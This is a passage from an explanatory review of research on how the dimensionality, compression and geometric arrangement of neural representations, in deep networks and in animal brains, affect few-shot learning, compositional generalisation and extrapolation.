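This does not show that the brain's code is high-dimensional in the same way. Elmoznino and Bonner use simulations to explain that a model with many dimensions is more likely to include the ones a brain area uses, even if nobody designed it to match. A model with a single dimension could succeed only if that dimension happened to be the right one. The same reasoning applies to new classes, because a representation that keeps many properties of an image is more likely to include those that a later task needs.

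Elmoznino and Bonner found that training raises dimensionality, whereas Chou and colleagues found the highest dimension in untrained networks. These findings can both be true because Elmoznino and Bonner pooled images of all kinds, so their measure includes the differences between classes, while Chou and colleagues measured the spread within each class. Training can reduce the variation within classes and add new directions that separate them. In the extreme case where each of 1,000 classes has shrunk to a point, the dimension within every class is zero, but the pooled points can still span 999 dimensions.

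## When do fewer dimensions help, and when do more?

The experiments on image models suggest that strong compression often harms transfer to new classes, but they don't show why extra dimensions would help or whether they always do. Three mathematical theories relate the dimension of a representation to how well a simple readout can use it, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In the first, known classes are easier to separate when each varies along fewer dimensions. In the second, new classes are easier to learn from a few examples when each varies along more dimensions. The third covers sets of tasks that share latent variables, for which the best representation has few effective dimensions when examples are scarce and more when they are plentiful.

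The theories are compatible because they concern different tasks and hold different things fixed. "More dimensions" can also mean two different changes to a representation that have opposite effects on the error.

### Separating known classes

Suppose a layer of N units represents P classes, each as an object manifold, and each class gets one of two labels at random. A flat boundary separates the labels if it puts every point of every class on the correct side. According to *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, when P and N are both large, such a boundary almost always exists if P/N is below a critical value, called the manifold capacity, and almost never exists if P/N is above it. The capacity can't exceed 2, which it reaches when every class has shrunk to a single point, so a layer of 100 units can support such a boundary for at most about 200 classes.

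Chou and colleagues express the same idea as a number of dimensions. They project the classes onto a random subspace and find the smallest one, with $N_{\text{crit}}$ dimensions, in which the classes are still separable at least half the time. The capacity is $P/N_{\text{crit}}$, and

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\left(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\right)}$$

Chou and colleagues used two markers to predict transfer, the effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ and the effective utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, which is low for over-compressed classes. This Ψ is unrelated to the Ψ of causal emergence. The effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ measures how widely a class spreads relative to the position of its centre, and it falls when the class centres move apart. All three measures depend on anchor points, the points that most constrain where the boundary can go. The idea of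 anchor points goes back to *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017).

With 100 classes, an effective dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is 1,000/1.8, or about 556. Halving the dimension halves this to 278.

Dimension matters here because the boundary must keep each class entirely on one side. If a class stretched without limit along D directions, a flat boundary could do this only by running parallel to all of them, so P such classes would restrict the boundary in about P × D dimensions. Real classes are finite and restrict it less.

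Capacity depends on a class's radius $R$ as well as its dimension $D$. In the example, halving the radius instead of the dimension would reduce $N_{\text{crit}}$ to 222. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) describes a trade-off in which capacity stays the same as long as $R\sqrt{D}$ does. A class can therefore have four times as many dimensions without reducing capacity if its radius is halved.

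A network may not be able to change one of these quantities without changing the others, because Chou and colleagues define all three as ratios of the same few averages. The formula combines these ratios to give $N_{\text{crit}}$ exactly. If classes shrink towards points, for example, the radius falls towards zero, but the utility falls too, and $N_{\text{crit}}$ never drops below P/2.

Capacity theory also assumes that whoever draws the boundary already knows every point of every class, rather than having to infer a class from a few examples. It therefore calculates how many known classes a layer can keep apart. A low effective dimension can help separate known classes and still accompany poor transfer to new ones, as it did in Chou and colleagues' experiments.

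### Learning a new class from a few examples

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, study a learner that sees only m examples of each of two new classes, such as coatis and numbats. The learner averages the representations of each class's examples into a prototype and assigns a new image to the nearer prototype. The error on images of class a is approximately the share of a bell curve that lies beyond a signal-to-noise ratio, whose main terms are

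$$\mathrm{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\;\frac{\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2 + \left(R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1\right)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_a m} + \dfrac{\lVert\Delta x_0\cdot U_b\rVert^2}{m} + \lVert\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\rVert^2}}$$

A ratio of 0 gives an error of 50 per cent, a ratio of 1 gives 16 per cent and a ratio of 2 gives about 2 per cent.

The signal, $\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2$, is the squared distance between the centres of the two classes, divided by the squared radius of class a. The next term is a bias that arises when one class has a larger radius than the other. A prototype averaged from a few widely scattered examples tends to land far from its class's true centre, and therefore far from most images, including those of its own class. The learner then assigns too many images from the larger class to the smaller one. With one example each of prairie gentian and plumbago, two flowering plants, it recognised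 87 per cent of the prairie gentians but only 44 per cent of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

In the denominator, $D_a$ is the participation ratio of class a. The other two terms measure signal–noise overlap, which is how much each class varies along the line joining the two centres. Only variation along that line moves an image towards the wrong prototype. U contains a class's directions of variation, each scaled by how far the class extends along it.

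To see the effect of dimension alone, suppose the classes are the same size, the signal is 0.5, there is no overlap and the learner has one example of each class. The ratio is then $0.25\sqrt{D}$. Raising the dimension from 10 to 40 doubles the ratio from 0.79 to 1.58, and the error falls from 21 to 6 per cent. Using four examples of each class at dimension 10 would reduce the error by the same amount, because the ratio depends on D × m.

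More dimensions help by making accidental resemblances rarer. Suppose a learner has seen one photograph of a coati and one of a numbat, and must classify a new photograph of a coati. Each photograph differs from the average for its species in ways such as pose, lighting and background. If photographs can vary in only a few directions, the new one may well share the numbat photograph's quirks, or have quirks opposite to those of the first coati photograph. When the same amount of variation is spread over many directions, the quirks of two photographs are almost at right angles. In $D$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$ in size, which is 0.32 for 10 dimensions and 0.16 for 40. The distances the learner compares therefore depend less on which examples it happened to see.

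More examples also average out the quirks, so adding dimensions helps less. Suppose each overlap in the example above is 0.02. With one example per class, going from 10 to 40 dimensions cuts the error from 25 to 16 per cent. With 100 examples per class, the same increase cuts the error only from 4.3 to 4.0 per cent, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the overlap, which more examples cannot remove.

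Sorscher and colleagues also consider a learner that sees no images of the new classes. It builds prototypes from the classes' names, using a language model's representations of words and a map from words to images learned on familiar classes. These prototypes gave 93.4 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the 92.0 per cent from one image per class. The formula for this case has no dimension term, because a prototype built from a name doesn't depend on a random choice of images. If the readout in Rajpal and Goodman's networks stays fixed on a new system, it isn't learning from a few examples either, and this argument gives no reason to expect a benefit from higher dimension.

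### Prototypes and nearest neighbours

In the earlier argument about covering a space with examples, the learner copies the answer of the nearest example. A prototype learner only has to locate the centre of each class.

Sorscher and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner on a trained image network. The nearest-neighbour learner did better only when the number of examples exceeded roughly $e^{D/10}$, which is about 3 examples in 10 dimensions and about 55 in 40 dimensions. So whether high dimension helps or hurts depends partly on the learner.

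Sorscher and colleagues tested the prototype learner on representations from a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, using pairs drawn from 1,000 new classes. With five examples of each class, it was 98.6 per cent accurate, compared with only about 50 to 65 per cent when it used representations from an untrained network or raw pixels. The formula closely predicted the errors on individual pairs, even though real classes are not the ellipsoids that the theory assumes. With up to about eight examples, a more sophisticated linear classifier did no better than prototypes.

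The signal also contributed to this success. In several trained networks, the dimension of the class manifolds grew greatly in the early layers and shrank in the late ones, yet few-shot learning of new classes kept improving because the signal rose sharply near the end. These networks had trained on 1,000 classes, a setting in which most networks showed little or no tunnel effect.

In recordings from macaque monkeys, by contrast, dimension was lowest in V4, an intermediate visual area, and rose again in the inferotemporal cortex, which comes later in the visual pathway. With five examples per class, accuracy on 64 artificial objects was 84 per cent using the inferotemporal recordings, 80 per cent using AlexNet, an older network, and 93 per cent using ResNet-50. Brains and networks can therefore perform similarly with quite different combinations of signal and dimension.

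### Tasks that share latent variables

Both theories so far treat each class as a separate cloud. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) instead starts from latent variables that many tasks share. For example, pictures of simple shapes might vary in shape, size, position and orientation. One task is to tell hearts from circles, and another is to tell large shapes from small ones. Each task corresponds to a flat boundary in the space of latent variables, and the learner has to find a matching boundary in the space of neural activity.

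The learner adds up the activity patterns of the p training examples, with a plus sign for one label and a minus sign for the other, and uses the total as its weights. When the labels are balanced, the weights point from the average of one group to the average of the other, much as with prototypes. The error averaged over all tasks is

$$E_g = \frac{1}{\pi}\tan^{-1}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2p\,c^2\,\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1}{f} + \frac{1}{s} - 1}$$

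PR is the participation ratio of all the activity. The neural–latent correlation c is high when individual units' activity closely follows the latent variables. The signal–signal factorisation f reaches its maximum of 1 when the activity represents independent variables along uncorrelated directions with equal variance. The signal–noise factorisation s is high when little of the activity unrelated to the latent variables lies along those directions.

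The error falls when any of the four quantities rises and the others stay fixed. The number of examples, p, appears only in the term with c and PR, so dimension and correlation matter most when examples are scarce. With unlimited examples, the error depends only on the two kinds of factorisation.

### Two ways to add dimensions

Since PR is in the denominator, it may look as if higher dimension always helps. A simple case shows why it does not. Suppose a layer encodes d latent variables along separate directions, each with a variance of 1. It also has unrelated activity, or noise, with a total variance of V spread evenly over k other directions. Substituting these values into the definitions gives $f = 1$, $1/s = 0$ and

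$$E_g = \frac{1}{\pi}\tan^{-1}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2p}\left(d + \frac{V^2}{k}\right)}$$

With 10 latent variables, a noise variance of 20 spread over 10 directions and 100 training examples, the participation ratio is 18 and the error is 23 per cent. Two different changes would each raise the participation ratio to 45:

| Change | Participation ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 23% |
| Spread the same noise over 40 directions | 45 | 16% |
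| Add 30 variables, each with a variance of 1, that the tasks don't use | 45 | 27% |

Spreading the noise helps because, as Sorscher and colleagues explain, it makes two examples less likely to have similar noise. Adding variables puts new activity into the representation, which is just more noise for these tasks. The participation ratio can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't by itself show whether an increase in dimension will help.

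Compression helps here only if it removes variables that the tasks don't depend on. In the third row, removing the 30 irrelevant variables would lower the error. But if the tasks depended equally on all 40 variables, a code that kept only 10 of them would have an error of at least 33 per cent, however many examples the learner had, whereas a code that kept all 40 could bring the error as close to zero as desired with enough examples.

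### The best code for a given number of examples

Wakhloo and colleagues also worked out which code minimises the error when the latent variables are given and the code is free to vary. The best code represents independent latent variables along separate directions, with variances

$$\psi_i = C\,\frac{\omega_i}{2p\,\omega_i + \pi\sum_k \omega_k}$$

where $\omega_i$ is the variance of latent variable i and C is any constant. In this model, variables with more variance are more informative, because they have more influence on the labels of a typical task.

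Suppose there are 20 latent variables, 10 with a variance of 9 and 10 with a variance of 1. With 10 training examples, the best code gives each strong variable about six times as much variance as each weak one, and its participation ratio is about 13. With 1,000 examples, the best code gives all 20 almost equal variance, and its participation ratio is close to 20. When examples are scarce, the learner can't estimate how the weak variables affect the answer, so those variables mostly add noise. They become useful once there are enough examples to estimate their effects.

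This is a good argument for compression early in learning, but only for mild compression. The formula never reduces a latent variable's variance to zero, whereas a narrow layer may have to discard some variables completely. If all the latent variables are equally informative, the formula gives them equal variance even when there are very few examples. Compression helps by reducing the variance of the less informative variables, so the benefit depends on knowing which ones those are. Wakhloo and colleagues acknowledge that low-variance variables may be of greater interest in some datasets, in which case one would have to rescale them before applying the theory.

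### Networks, monkeys and rats

Wakhloo and colleagues first tested their error formula on a small artificial network. They scrambled 40 latent variables by passing them through a network with random weights, trained a second network on 500 tasks, and examined its layers using 300 new tasks. The formula closely matched the actual errors. Each ReLU step raised the dimension and lowered the correlation, while each linear step did the reverse, and the error changed little overall. Both kinds of factorisation improved up to the last hidden layer.

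In a larger network that locates 12 points on a mouse's body in photographs, the formula was slightly biased but still accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variance in error between layers. Dimension rose and correlation fell from the network's earlier layers to its later ones.

The formula also worked well on macaque recordings, where the latent variables were the size, position and angle of an object. Activity in the inferotemporal cortex gave lower errors than activity in V4. It had a higher dimension, but the largest difference was in signal–noise factorisation, as activity unrelated to the latent variables overlapped much less with the directions that encoded them.

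The rat data are especially relevant because they appear to be the same maze recordings in which Rajpal and Goodman looked for causal emergence. Wakhloo and colleagues used 19 neurons from the prefrontal cortex and 24 from CA1 in every session, so differences in the number of neurons recorded could not create the trends.

Over the first four sessions, the total dimension of the activity fell as the rats' performance improved, then rose again in the later sessions. The dimension of the activity related to the rat's position and velocity rose throughout training. Wakhloo and colleagues infer that the early fall in the total came from the loss of activity unrelated to navigation. Anyone measuring only the total might have concluded from that fall that learning compresses the neural code.

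The optimal-code theory has weaker support than the error formula. It predicts that correlation should be highest early in learning and then fall, but in the rats it rose over the first four sessions before falling. Wakhloo and colleagues respond that the early code was probably far from optimal, so the prediction should apply only once performance levels off. That is reasonable, but it leaves only the last few sessions to test the theory. They also point out that recordings from a few dozen neurons may misrepresent the dimension of a whole brain area.

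### Why the theories do not conflict

The three theories ask about dimension in different situations:

| | Separating known classes | Learning a new class | Learning tasks with shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner has | Every point of every class | A few examples of each class | Some labelled examples of each task |
| What the dimension counts | Variation within each class | Variation within each class | All activity, relevant or not |
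| What stays fixed | Radius and utility | Signal, class sizes and overlaps | The latent variables, while the code can change |
| Better dimension | Lower | Higher | Lower with few examples, higher with many |

The clearest apparent contradiction is between the last two columns, since both concern learning from few examples. Sorscher and colleagues hold the amount of variation within a class fixed and ask what happens when it spreads over more directions. Wakhloo and colleagues let the code change freely, so the best code can remove harmful noise altogether. The remaining variance must then be divided among the useful variables, and a learner with few examples does better if the code concentrates it on the most informative ones. Wakhloo and colleagues explain the difference similarly, saying that dimension has the same kind of benefit in both formulas but that a real code can't raise it without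 affecting the other quantities.

A representation can also make known classes easy to separate and new classes easy to learn. Suppose round classes become half as wide and vary along four times as many dimensions, while their centres stay put. By the trade-off in capacity theory, known classes remain about as easy to separate. But Sorscher and colleagues' signal quadruples and $\sqrt{D}$ doubles, so without overlap or bias the signal-to-noise ratio for learning a new class rises eightfold.

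The theories make simplifications that limit what they can explain about OOD generalisation. All of them use flat decision boundaries, and two use very simple learning rules. Wakhloo and colleagues found that their predicted errors correlated strongly with those of a more powerful linear classifier, but they left nonlinear readouts as an open problem. The formulas also approximate neural activity by Gaussian distributions or simple shapes, which has worked well in the tests so far.

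A more serious limitation is that the test examples always come from the same distribution as the examples used to fit the readout. The classes or tasks may be new to the network, but the readout is fitted to labelled data from them, as in a linear probe. None of the theories covers a fixed network tested on images with fog, a new camera or a reversed correlation between background and label. Wakhloo and colleagues leave test data with different statistics to future work.

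### A test on unseen rules

*Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) applied the few-shot theory to a more demanding kind of novelty. The task is a simplified version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test. A network sees a row of three panels that follows a rule, such as "all the objects have the same shape", and has to choose which of two other rows follows the same rule.

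Shang and colleagues used 40 rules, each applying a relation (such as "constant") to an attribute (such as shape). They trained networks to classify rows by 35 of the rules and withheld the other five, repeating this with 15 different splits. To test a withheld rule, they compared the network's representation of the sample row, its only example of the rule, with those of the two choices and picked the nearer one. Guessing would give an error of 50 per cent.

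They tested ResNet-50, a vision transformer, and two networks built for relational reasoning, the Wild Relation Network and the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL). All four beat chance on withheld rules, and SCL had the lowest error. On questions that people also answered, SCL's average error was 26.8 per cent and the human average was 27.0 per cent. The signal-to-noise formula closely predicted the errors of all four networks on pairs of withheld rules.

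Ranking the four networks by dimension alone would have given the wrong order. Training lowered the dimension of the withheld rules' manifolds in SCL, the best of the four, and raised it in the other three. It also increased SCL's signal–noise overlap and reduced it in the others. SCL still did better because its signal grew much more. In the formula, without overlap or bias, halving the dimension reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by about 29 per cent, so a 41 per cent increase in signal offsets this.

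Signal and dimension tended to move in opposite directions during training in all four networks, although the formula doesn't require this. To explain the pattern, Shang and colleagues examined the subspace that the training rules occupy. The variance of the training rules' representations was concentrated in 35 principal components, one for each rule. As training increased the signal, the withheld rules' representations also fell increasingly within those 35 dimensions.

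This kind of compression can help because it discards variation irrelevant to all the training rules. It probably worked here because most of the withheld rules were new combinations of familiar parts. A network that has learned "constant number" and other rules about shape may already have directions that help it recognise "constant shape". But a rule with a new relation might depend on a direction that the training rules never used, and compression could remove that direction. Withholding every rule that uses a given relation would test this.

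Shang and colleagues also trained SCL to maximise the signal-to-noise ratio directly. This gave the withheld rules a higher dimension and less signal–noise overlap than cross-entropy training. The error was 16.2 per cent, not significantly different from the error with cross-entropy. A third objective, which pulls each example towards its class's prototype, also produced high-dimensional representations, but they had the weakest signal and an error of 22.7 per cent. Raising the dimension was therefore not enough to improve performance on unseen rules, even in a setting where the theory predicts that higher dimension helps, all else being equal.

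## Does the arrangement of dimensions matter more than their number?

Shang and colleagues raised the dimension of a network's representations without improving its performance on unseen rules. One explanation is that generalisation depends mainly on which latent variables a representation keeps and how it arranges them. A factorised, or disentangled, representation gives each latent variable its own direction, roughly at right angles to the others. A readout of one variable can then stay accurate when the others change, even if they appear in combinations that were absent from training.

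The evidence for this view is fairly good when familiar values appear in new combinations, but much weaker when values fall outside the training range.

### Three layouts in a plane

Suppose a layer represents a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle as four points in a plane. A linear classifier learns to tell red from blue using only the squares, and then has to classify the circles.

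| Layout | Red square | Blue square | Red circle | Blue circle | Circles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | Both |
| Reversed | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | Neither |
| Slanted | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 2) | (5, 2) | Only the blue one |

The classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two squares and calls everything to the right of it blue. This rule classifies both circles correctly in the orthogonal layout. In the reversed layout, the two circles swap places, so the classifier gets both wrong. The two layouts occupy the same four points, so they have the same dimension by every measure.

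In the slanted layout, colour varies in the same direction for both shapes, but changing the shape also moves the point three units to the right, so the red circle lands on the blue side. Labelled examples of all four combinations would fix this, because a tilted line can separate the colours. No straight line can separate them in the reversed layout, because the two red points sit at opposite corners of a square. A linear probe trained on all four combinations would score perfectly on the orthogonal and slanted layouts, although only the orthogonal one lets a classifier generalise from squares to circles.

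Slanting also impairs classification when the training data include every combination. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* describes a simulation that tilts a square layout into a parallelogram. The variables stay linearly separable, but classifiers trained on a few noisy examples perform poorly, which fits the factorisation terms in Wakhloo and colleagues' error formula. In macaque recordings, the factorisation of object identity and position increased from V4 to the inferotemporal cortex.

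### How many tasks it takes to recover the latent variables

A network may form a factorised code simply because it has to solve enough different tasks. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove a version of this for a network that receives repeated noisy observations of D latent variables, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function that loses no information. The network has to determine which side of several flat boundaries in the latent space the true point lies on, handling all the boundaries at once.

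The theorem has four conditions: the network gives the correct probability for every answer, the observations contain some noise, there are at least D tasks, and the directions perpendicular to the boundaries span the latent space. If they hold, the network's internal state must contain the best available estimate of the latent variables. If the output units also use a sigmoid or a similar function, a linear readout can extract this estimate to a good approximation.

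The reason is that a correct probability reveals a distance. After t observations with noise of standard deviation σ, the best estimate μ is their average (with the scrambling undone), and its standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$. For a boundary $c \cdot x = b$, where c has length one, the probability that the true point lies beyond it is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\cdot\mu - b}{\sigma/\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

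where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value. With σ = 0.2 and 20 observations, the standard error is about 0.045, so a probability of 84 per cent means that μ lies about 0.045 beyond the boundary. Distances from two lines that cross are enough to locate a point in a plane, and D independent distances locate it in D dimensions. Two parallel lines would only supply the same coordinate twice.

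With fewer than D tasks, the latent state can move in at least one direction without changing any answer, so the network can discard that direction. Image classifiers trained on few classes may lose useful distinctions for the same reason. Without noise, the answer is equally certain at any distance from the boundary, so the network can solve the tasks without representing distance.

To test the theorem, Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks with two latent variables. They froze each network, trained a linear decoder to read the variables from its activity in three quadrants of the latent plane, and tested the decoder on the fourth. The median r², the share of variance explained, was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for decoders trained on all four quadrants.

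With more latent variables, decoding was poor when there were fewer tasks than variables and improved once there were at least as many. GPT-2-style transformers were almost perfect from that point on, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks. In transformers, the directions that encoded different variables were also nearly orthogonal as soon as there were as many tasks as variables. The theorem guarantees orthogonality only when tasks far outnumber variables and the task boundaries are random, and the recurrent networks followed this prediction more closely than the transformers did.

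The number of tasks therefore has to grow only in proportion to the number of latent variables, whereas the number of examples needed to cover the latent space grows exponentially. Extra noise in training also helped. Networks trained on 3 tasks with it generalised about as well as networks trained on 12 tasks without it, even though the noise made them worse at the training tasks.

These are strong results about layout, but the test is easier than "zero-shot" suggests. The networks had trained on all four quadrants, and only the decoder was trained without the fourth. Every value of each variable in the missing quadrant also occurred in one of the other three, so the decoder was tested on new combinations of values from its training data. Withholding the quadrant from the network would be a harder test.

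The theorem also does not require a low-dimensional code, since the network can use any number of additional directions. In one recurrent network trained on 24 tasks, the activity settled onto a two-dimensional sheet, matching the two latent variables, but the first three principal components explained only about 85 per cent of the variance. The activity therefore had a low intrinsic dimension but did not use the fewest possible linear dimensions.

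### New combinations in vision models

Performance is much worse when the network itself has not seen the combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained ResNet-50 networks to name two attributes of an image, such as colour and shape, while leaving some pairings out of the training data. In the basic setting, each attribute had three values, and each value appeared with two of its three possible partners. The networks were almost perfect on familiar pairings, but on new ones their accuracy at naming coloured digits fell by around 78 per cent. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3 to 17 per cent.

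Drops of 60 to 80 per cent remained even with up to four times as many images of the same pairings. But that test was unusually hard because each value was paired with only one other value. If every red object in training is a square and every square is red, extra images of red squares cannot show the network which feature goes with which label.

Showing the networks a greater variety of pairings worked much better. When they had seen between a quarter and three quarters of all pairings, a probe trained on every combination could read both attributes perfectly, but the networks' own accuracy on unseen pairings was only 60 to 80 per cent. Like the slanted layout, their representations contained the right information in a form that the existing readout could not always use. Above three quarters, accuracy on unseen pairings exceeded 90 per cent on most datasets, and the representations had become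 nearly additive:

$$z_{\text{blue circle}} \approx z_{\text{blue square}} + z_{\text{red circle}} - z_{\text{red square}}$$

The same parallelogram appears when networks learning addition generalise. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the code is exactly additive and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier trained on two pairings per value can classify all the others correctly. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 pairings are enough.

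The experiments don't establish that the additive layout improved performance, because varying the training data changed both the layout and performance. The test also became easier as variety increased, since a network that has seen a colour with nine of its ten partners has only one pairing left to infer.

The same researchers later made a stronger claim in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026). They consider a fixed encoder and a linear classifier trained on a subset of the possible combinations of attribute values. The permitted subsets contain either just over half of all combinations, or one combination plus those that differ from it in a single attribute. They require the classifier to be right about every combination after training on any permitted subset, and to give the same probabilities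 whichever subset it was trained on. For attributes with two values each, they prove that the encoder's representations must then be additive, with different attributes on orthogonal directions. Any representations with this structure also meet the requirements.

The result is strict mostly because it requires identical probabilities, which the paper calls an idealisation. In a slightly slanted layout, changing a square to a circle might move the point half a unit to the right and two units up. A maximum-margin classifier, the kind this training approaches, can still learn from any three of the four combinations and get the fourth right, with only its boundaries and confidence changing. The proof therefore shows that orthogonality is necessary for perfectly stable generalisation, although some non-orthogonal codes still give correct answers.

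The same paper does find a minimum number of dimensions. Linear classifiers can recognise every combination of k attributes only if the representation has at least k dimensions, however many values each attribute has. For example, three attributes with two values each make eight combinations, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few. By this count, three dimensions could be enough for the latent variables in Rajpal and Goodman's experiment, although a ten-unit bottleneck worked best. Above the minimum, success depends on the layout of the representation.

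Large pretrained models have part of the predicted structure. In the image encoders CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, additive codes accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the measured variance, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. The average cosine similarity between directions for different attributes was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder (zero would mean a right angle). Attributes with ordered or continuous values typically needed at most four principal components each, and often at most two.

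Uselis and colleagues also trained probes on 10 per cent of the combinations in each of three datasets and tested them on unseen combinations. The more additive a model's code, the more accurate its probes were. This agrees with the theory, but it is a correlation between models that differ in many ways. Again, the test combinations were withheld only from the probes, not from the encoder's original training.

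Networks trained from scratch still do poorly on such tests. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports on more than 3,600 trained models, most of which fitted their training data perfectly and did well on new images of familiar combinations but failed on unseen combinations. On dSprites, a collection of simple shapes that vary in size, position and angle, almost every standard network scored exactly 0 per cent on the test set. The paper suggests that the networks may have enough spare capacity to memorise combinations, which leaves no pressure to separate the attributes. If so, compression could help by encouraging a better arrangement of dimensions.

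### When later layers mix the variables again

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, tested both the usefulness of a factorised code and a form of compression. They gave networks two coordinates, x and y, encoded by separate input units, and trained them to draw an image with a single blurred spot at that position. Training covered every value of x and every value of y, but left out the positions in a central square or in one corner.

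The inputs were perfectly factorised, yet the networks failed in the region missing from training. When the target was a single spot there, they produced several, blending training images that had the same x or the same y. Measurements of successive layers showed the two coordinates becoming increasingly mixed. Factorisation at one layer is therefore not enough for generalisation, because later layers can undo it. A factorised bottleneck followed by a deep network could fail in the same way, but a single linear readout has no later layers in which to mix the variables.

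Liang and colleagues found two remedies. One gave each coordinate value its own image-shaped filter and penalised filters that needed many independent patterns to describe them. This penalty directly favours low rank, but alone it only slightly improved performance in the missing region. A different penalty, which discouraged the patterns from varying sharply between neighbouring pixels or singling out individual positions, helped much more but somewhat reduced accuracy on familiar positions. Using both penalties worked best. Reducing the number of dimensions therefore helped mainly when combined with a constraint on what those dimensions could look like.

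The other remedy changed the training data but not the rank. The networks learned to draw a vertical stripe for each x and a horizontal stripe for each y. With stripes alone, they produced crosses at unseen positions. Adding a few spots from outside the missing region taught them to draw spots inside it. For an image N pixels wide, the number of training examples needed grew in proportion to N, compared with roughly N³ for networks trained only on spots. The task is artificial, and nobody knows how well either remedy would work in a large vision model, but the results show that a network can learn to combine variables without explicit pressure to compress.

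### Values outside the trained range

A factorised code helps much less with new values of a factor than with new combinations of familiar values. Placing size and colour on orthogonal axes lets a readout recognise a large red object after seeing large blue ones and small red ones, but it doesn't determine where the encoder will put an object larger than any in the training set.

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 approaches, to recover the factors behind an image, such as an object's size and position. They used separate test sets for new combinations of factors, values between those seen in training, and values beyond that range. Performance usually fell sharply on all three, most of all for photographs of real objects on a robotic finger. On a dataset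 of computer-generated rooms, however, many models coped with new combinations and intermediate values, but not with values beyond the training range.

The errors on out-of-range values had a clear pattern. Schott and colleagues compared each prediction $\hat y$ with the true value y and the training average $\bar y$:

$$r = \frac{|\hat y - \bar y|}{|y - \bar y|}$$

If the average size in training is 3 and the network predicts 4 for an object of size 6, r is one third. Most values of r were between 0 and 1, so the models' predictions for unfamiliar values usually fell between the training average and the true value. But the errors were usually confined to the unfamiliar factor. For a heart larger than any in training, a model would get the size wrong but still predict the position fairly accurately. In this respect, even the ordinary networks treated the factors as partly separate.

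Methods designed to learn disentangled representations did no better than ordinary supervised training, although among those methods, more disentangled representations tended to support better predictions (a correlation of 0.63). When the experimenters supplied a perfectly disentangled code for both the training and test images, a readout trained only on the training range reached an R² of at least 0.99. So the readout could extrapolate, but the encoders did not produce the right code for unfamiliar images. The models are from 2021 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the largest current systems, but the distinction between a good layout on familiar data and one that extends to unfamiliar data still applies.

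This may also explain why earlier work was more favourable to disentanglement. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues trained 3,600 networks to solve visual puzzles using representations from 360 models. The networks learned from fewer examples when the representations were more disentangled. But the test puzzles came from the same distribution as the training puzzles, so the experiment did not measure extrapolation.

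Networks generalise to some new values more easily than others because those values share features with familiar ones. Cooper et al., in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, found that networks recognised objects in unfamiliar orientations better when they had trained on more familiar objects, but only if the new orientation was a two-dimensional rotation of a familiar one, which turns the picture without revealing a new side of the object. They suggest that the networks succeed through units tuned to features that familiar and unfamiliar objects share, and present some supporting data.

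### Straight and curved codes

A linear readout can extrapolate only if the code continues in roughly the same direction beyond the training range. Suppose a layer encodes an angle as a position on a flat circle, and a linear decoder learns to read the angle near zero. The decoder follows the circle's tangent at zero, so its output is proportional to the sine of the angle. Its output is about 29 degrees when the true angle is 30, about 57 when it is 90, and about 50 when it is 120. The circle is low-dimensional by either measure, but the decoder fails because the code bends away from the direction it learned.

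Recordings from mice suggest that both curvature and dimension matter. *Generalizable Representation Geometry for Grating Stimuli in Primary Visual Cortex* (2025) analyses responses to striped patterns (gratings) at different orientations. A decoder trained on a limited range of orientations also worked on unseen ranges, and how well it generalised correlated with both the dimension and the curvature of the neural manifold. Ye (2026), in *Towards Understanding Robust Neural Coding Through Representational Geometry*, interprets this pattern as support for the hypothesis that lower-dimensional, straighter manifolds generalise better.

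This supports the low-dimensional view in a test on new values of a continuous variable, where factorised codes help least. But dimension and curvature are hard to separate, because a curve that keeps bending into new directions also spans more linear dimensions. In a ring of very narrowly tuned neurons, for example, a decoder trained on one arc learns nothing about the neurons that respond elsewhere, and its failure there could equally be attributed to high linear dimension or high curvature. A correlation with both measures doesn't show that reducing the dimension would help if the curvature stayed the same. The orientations were also new only to the decoder, since the mouse's visual cortex had presumably already responded to edges at every angle.

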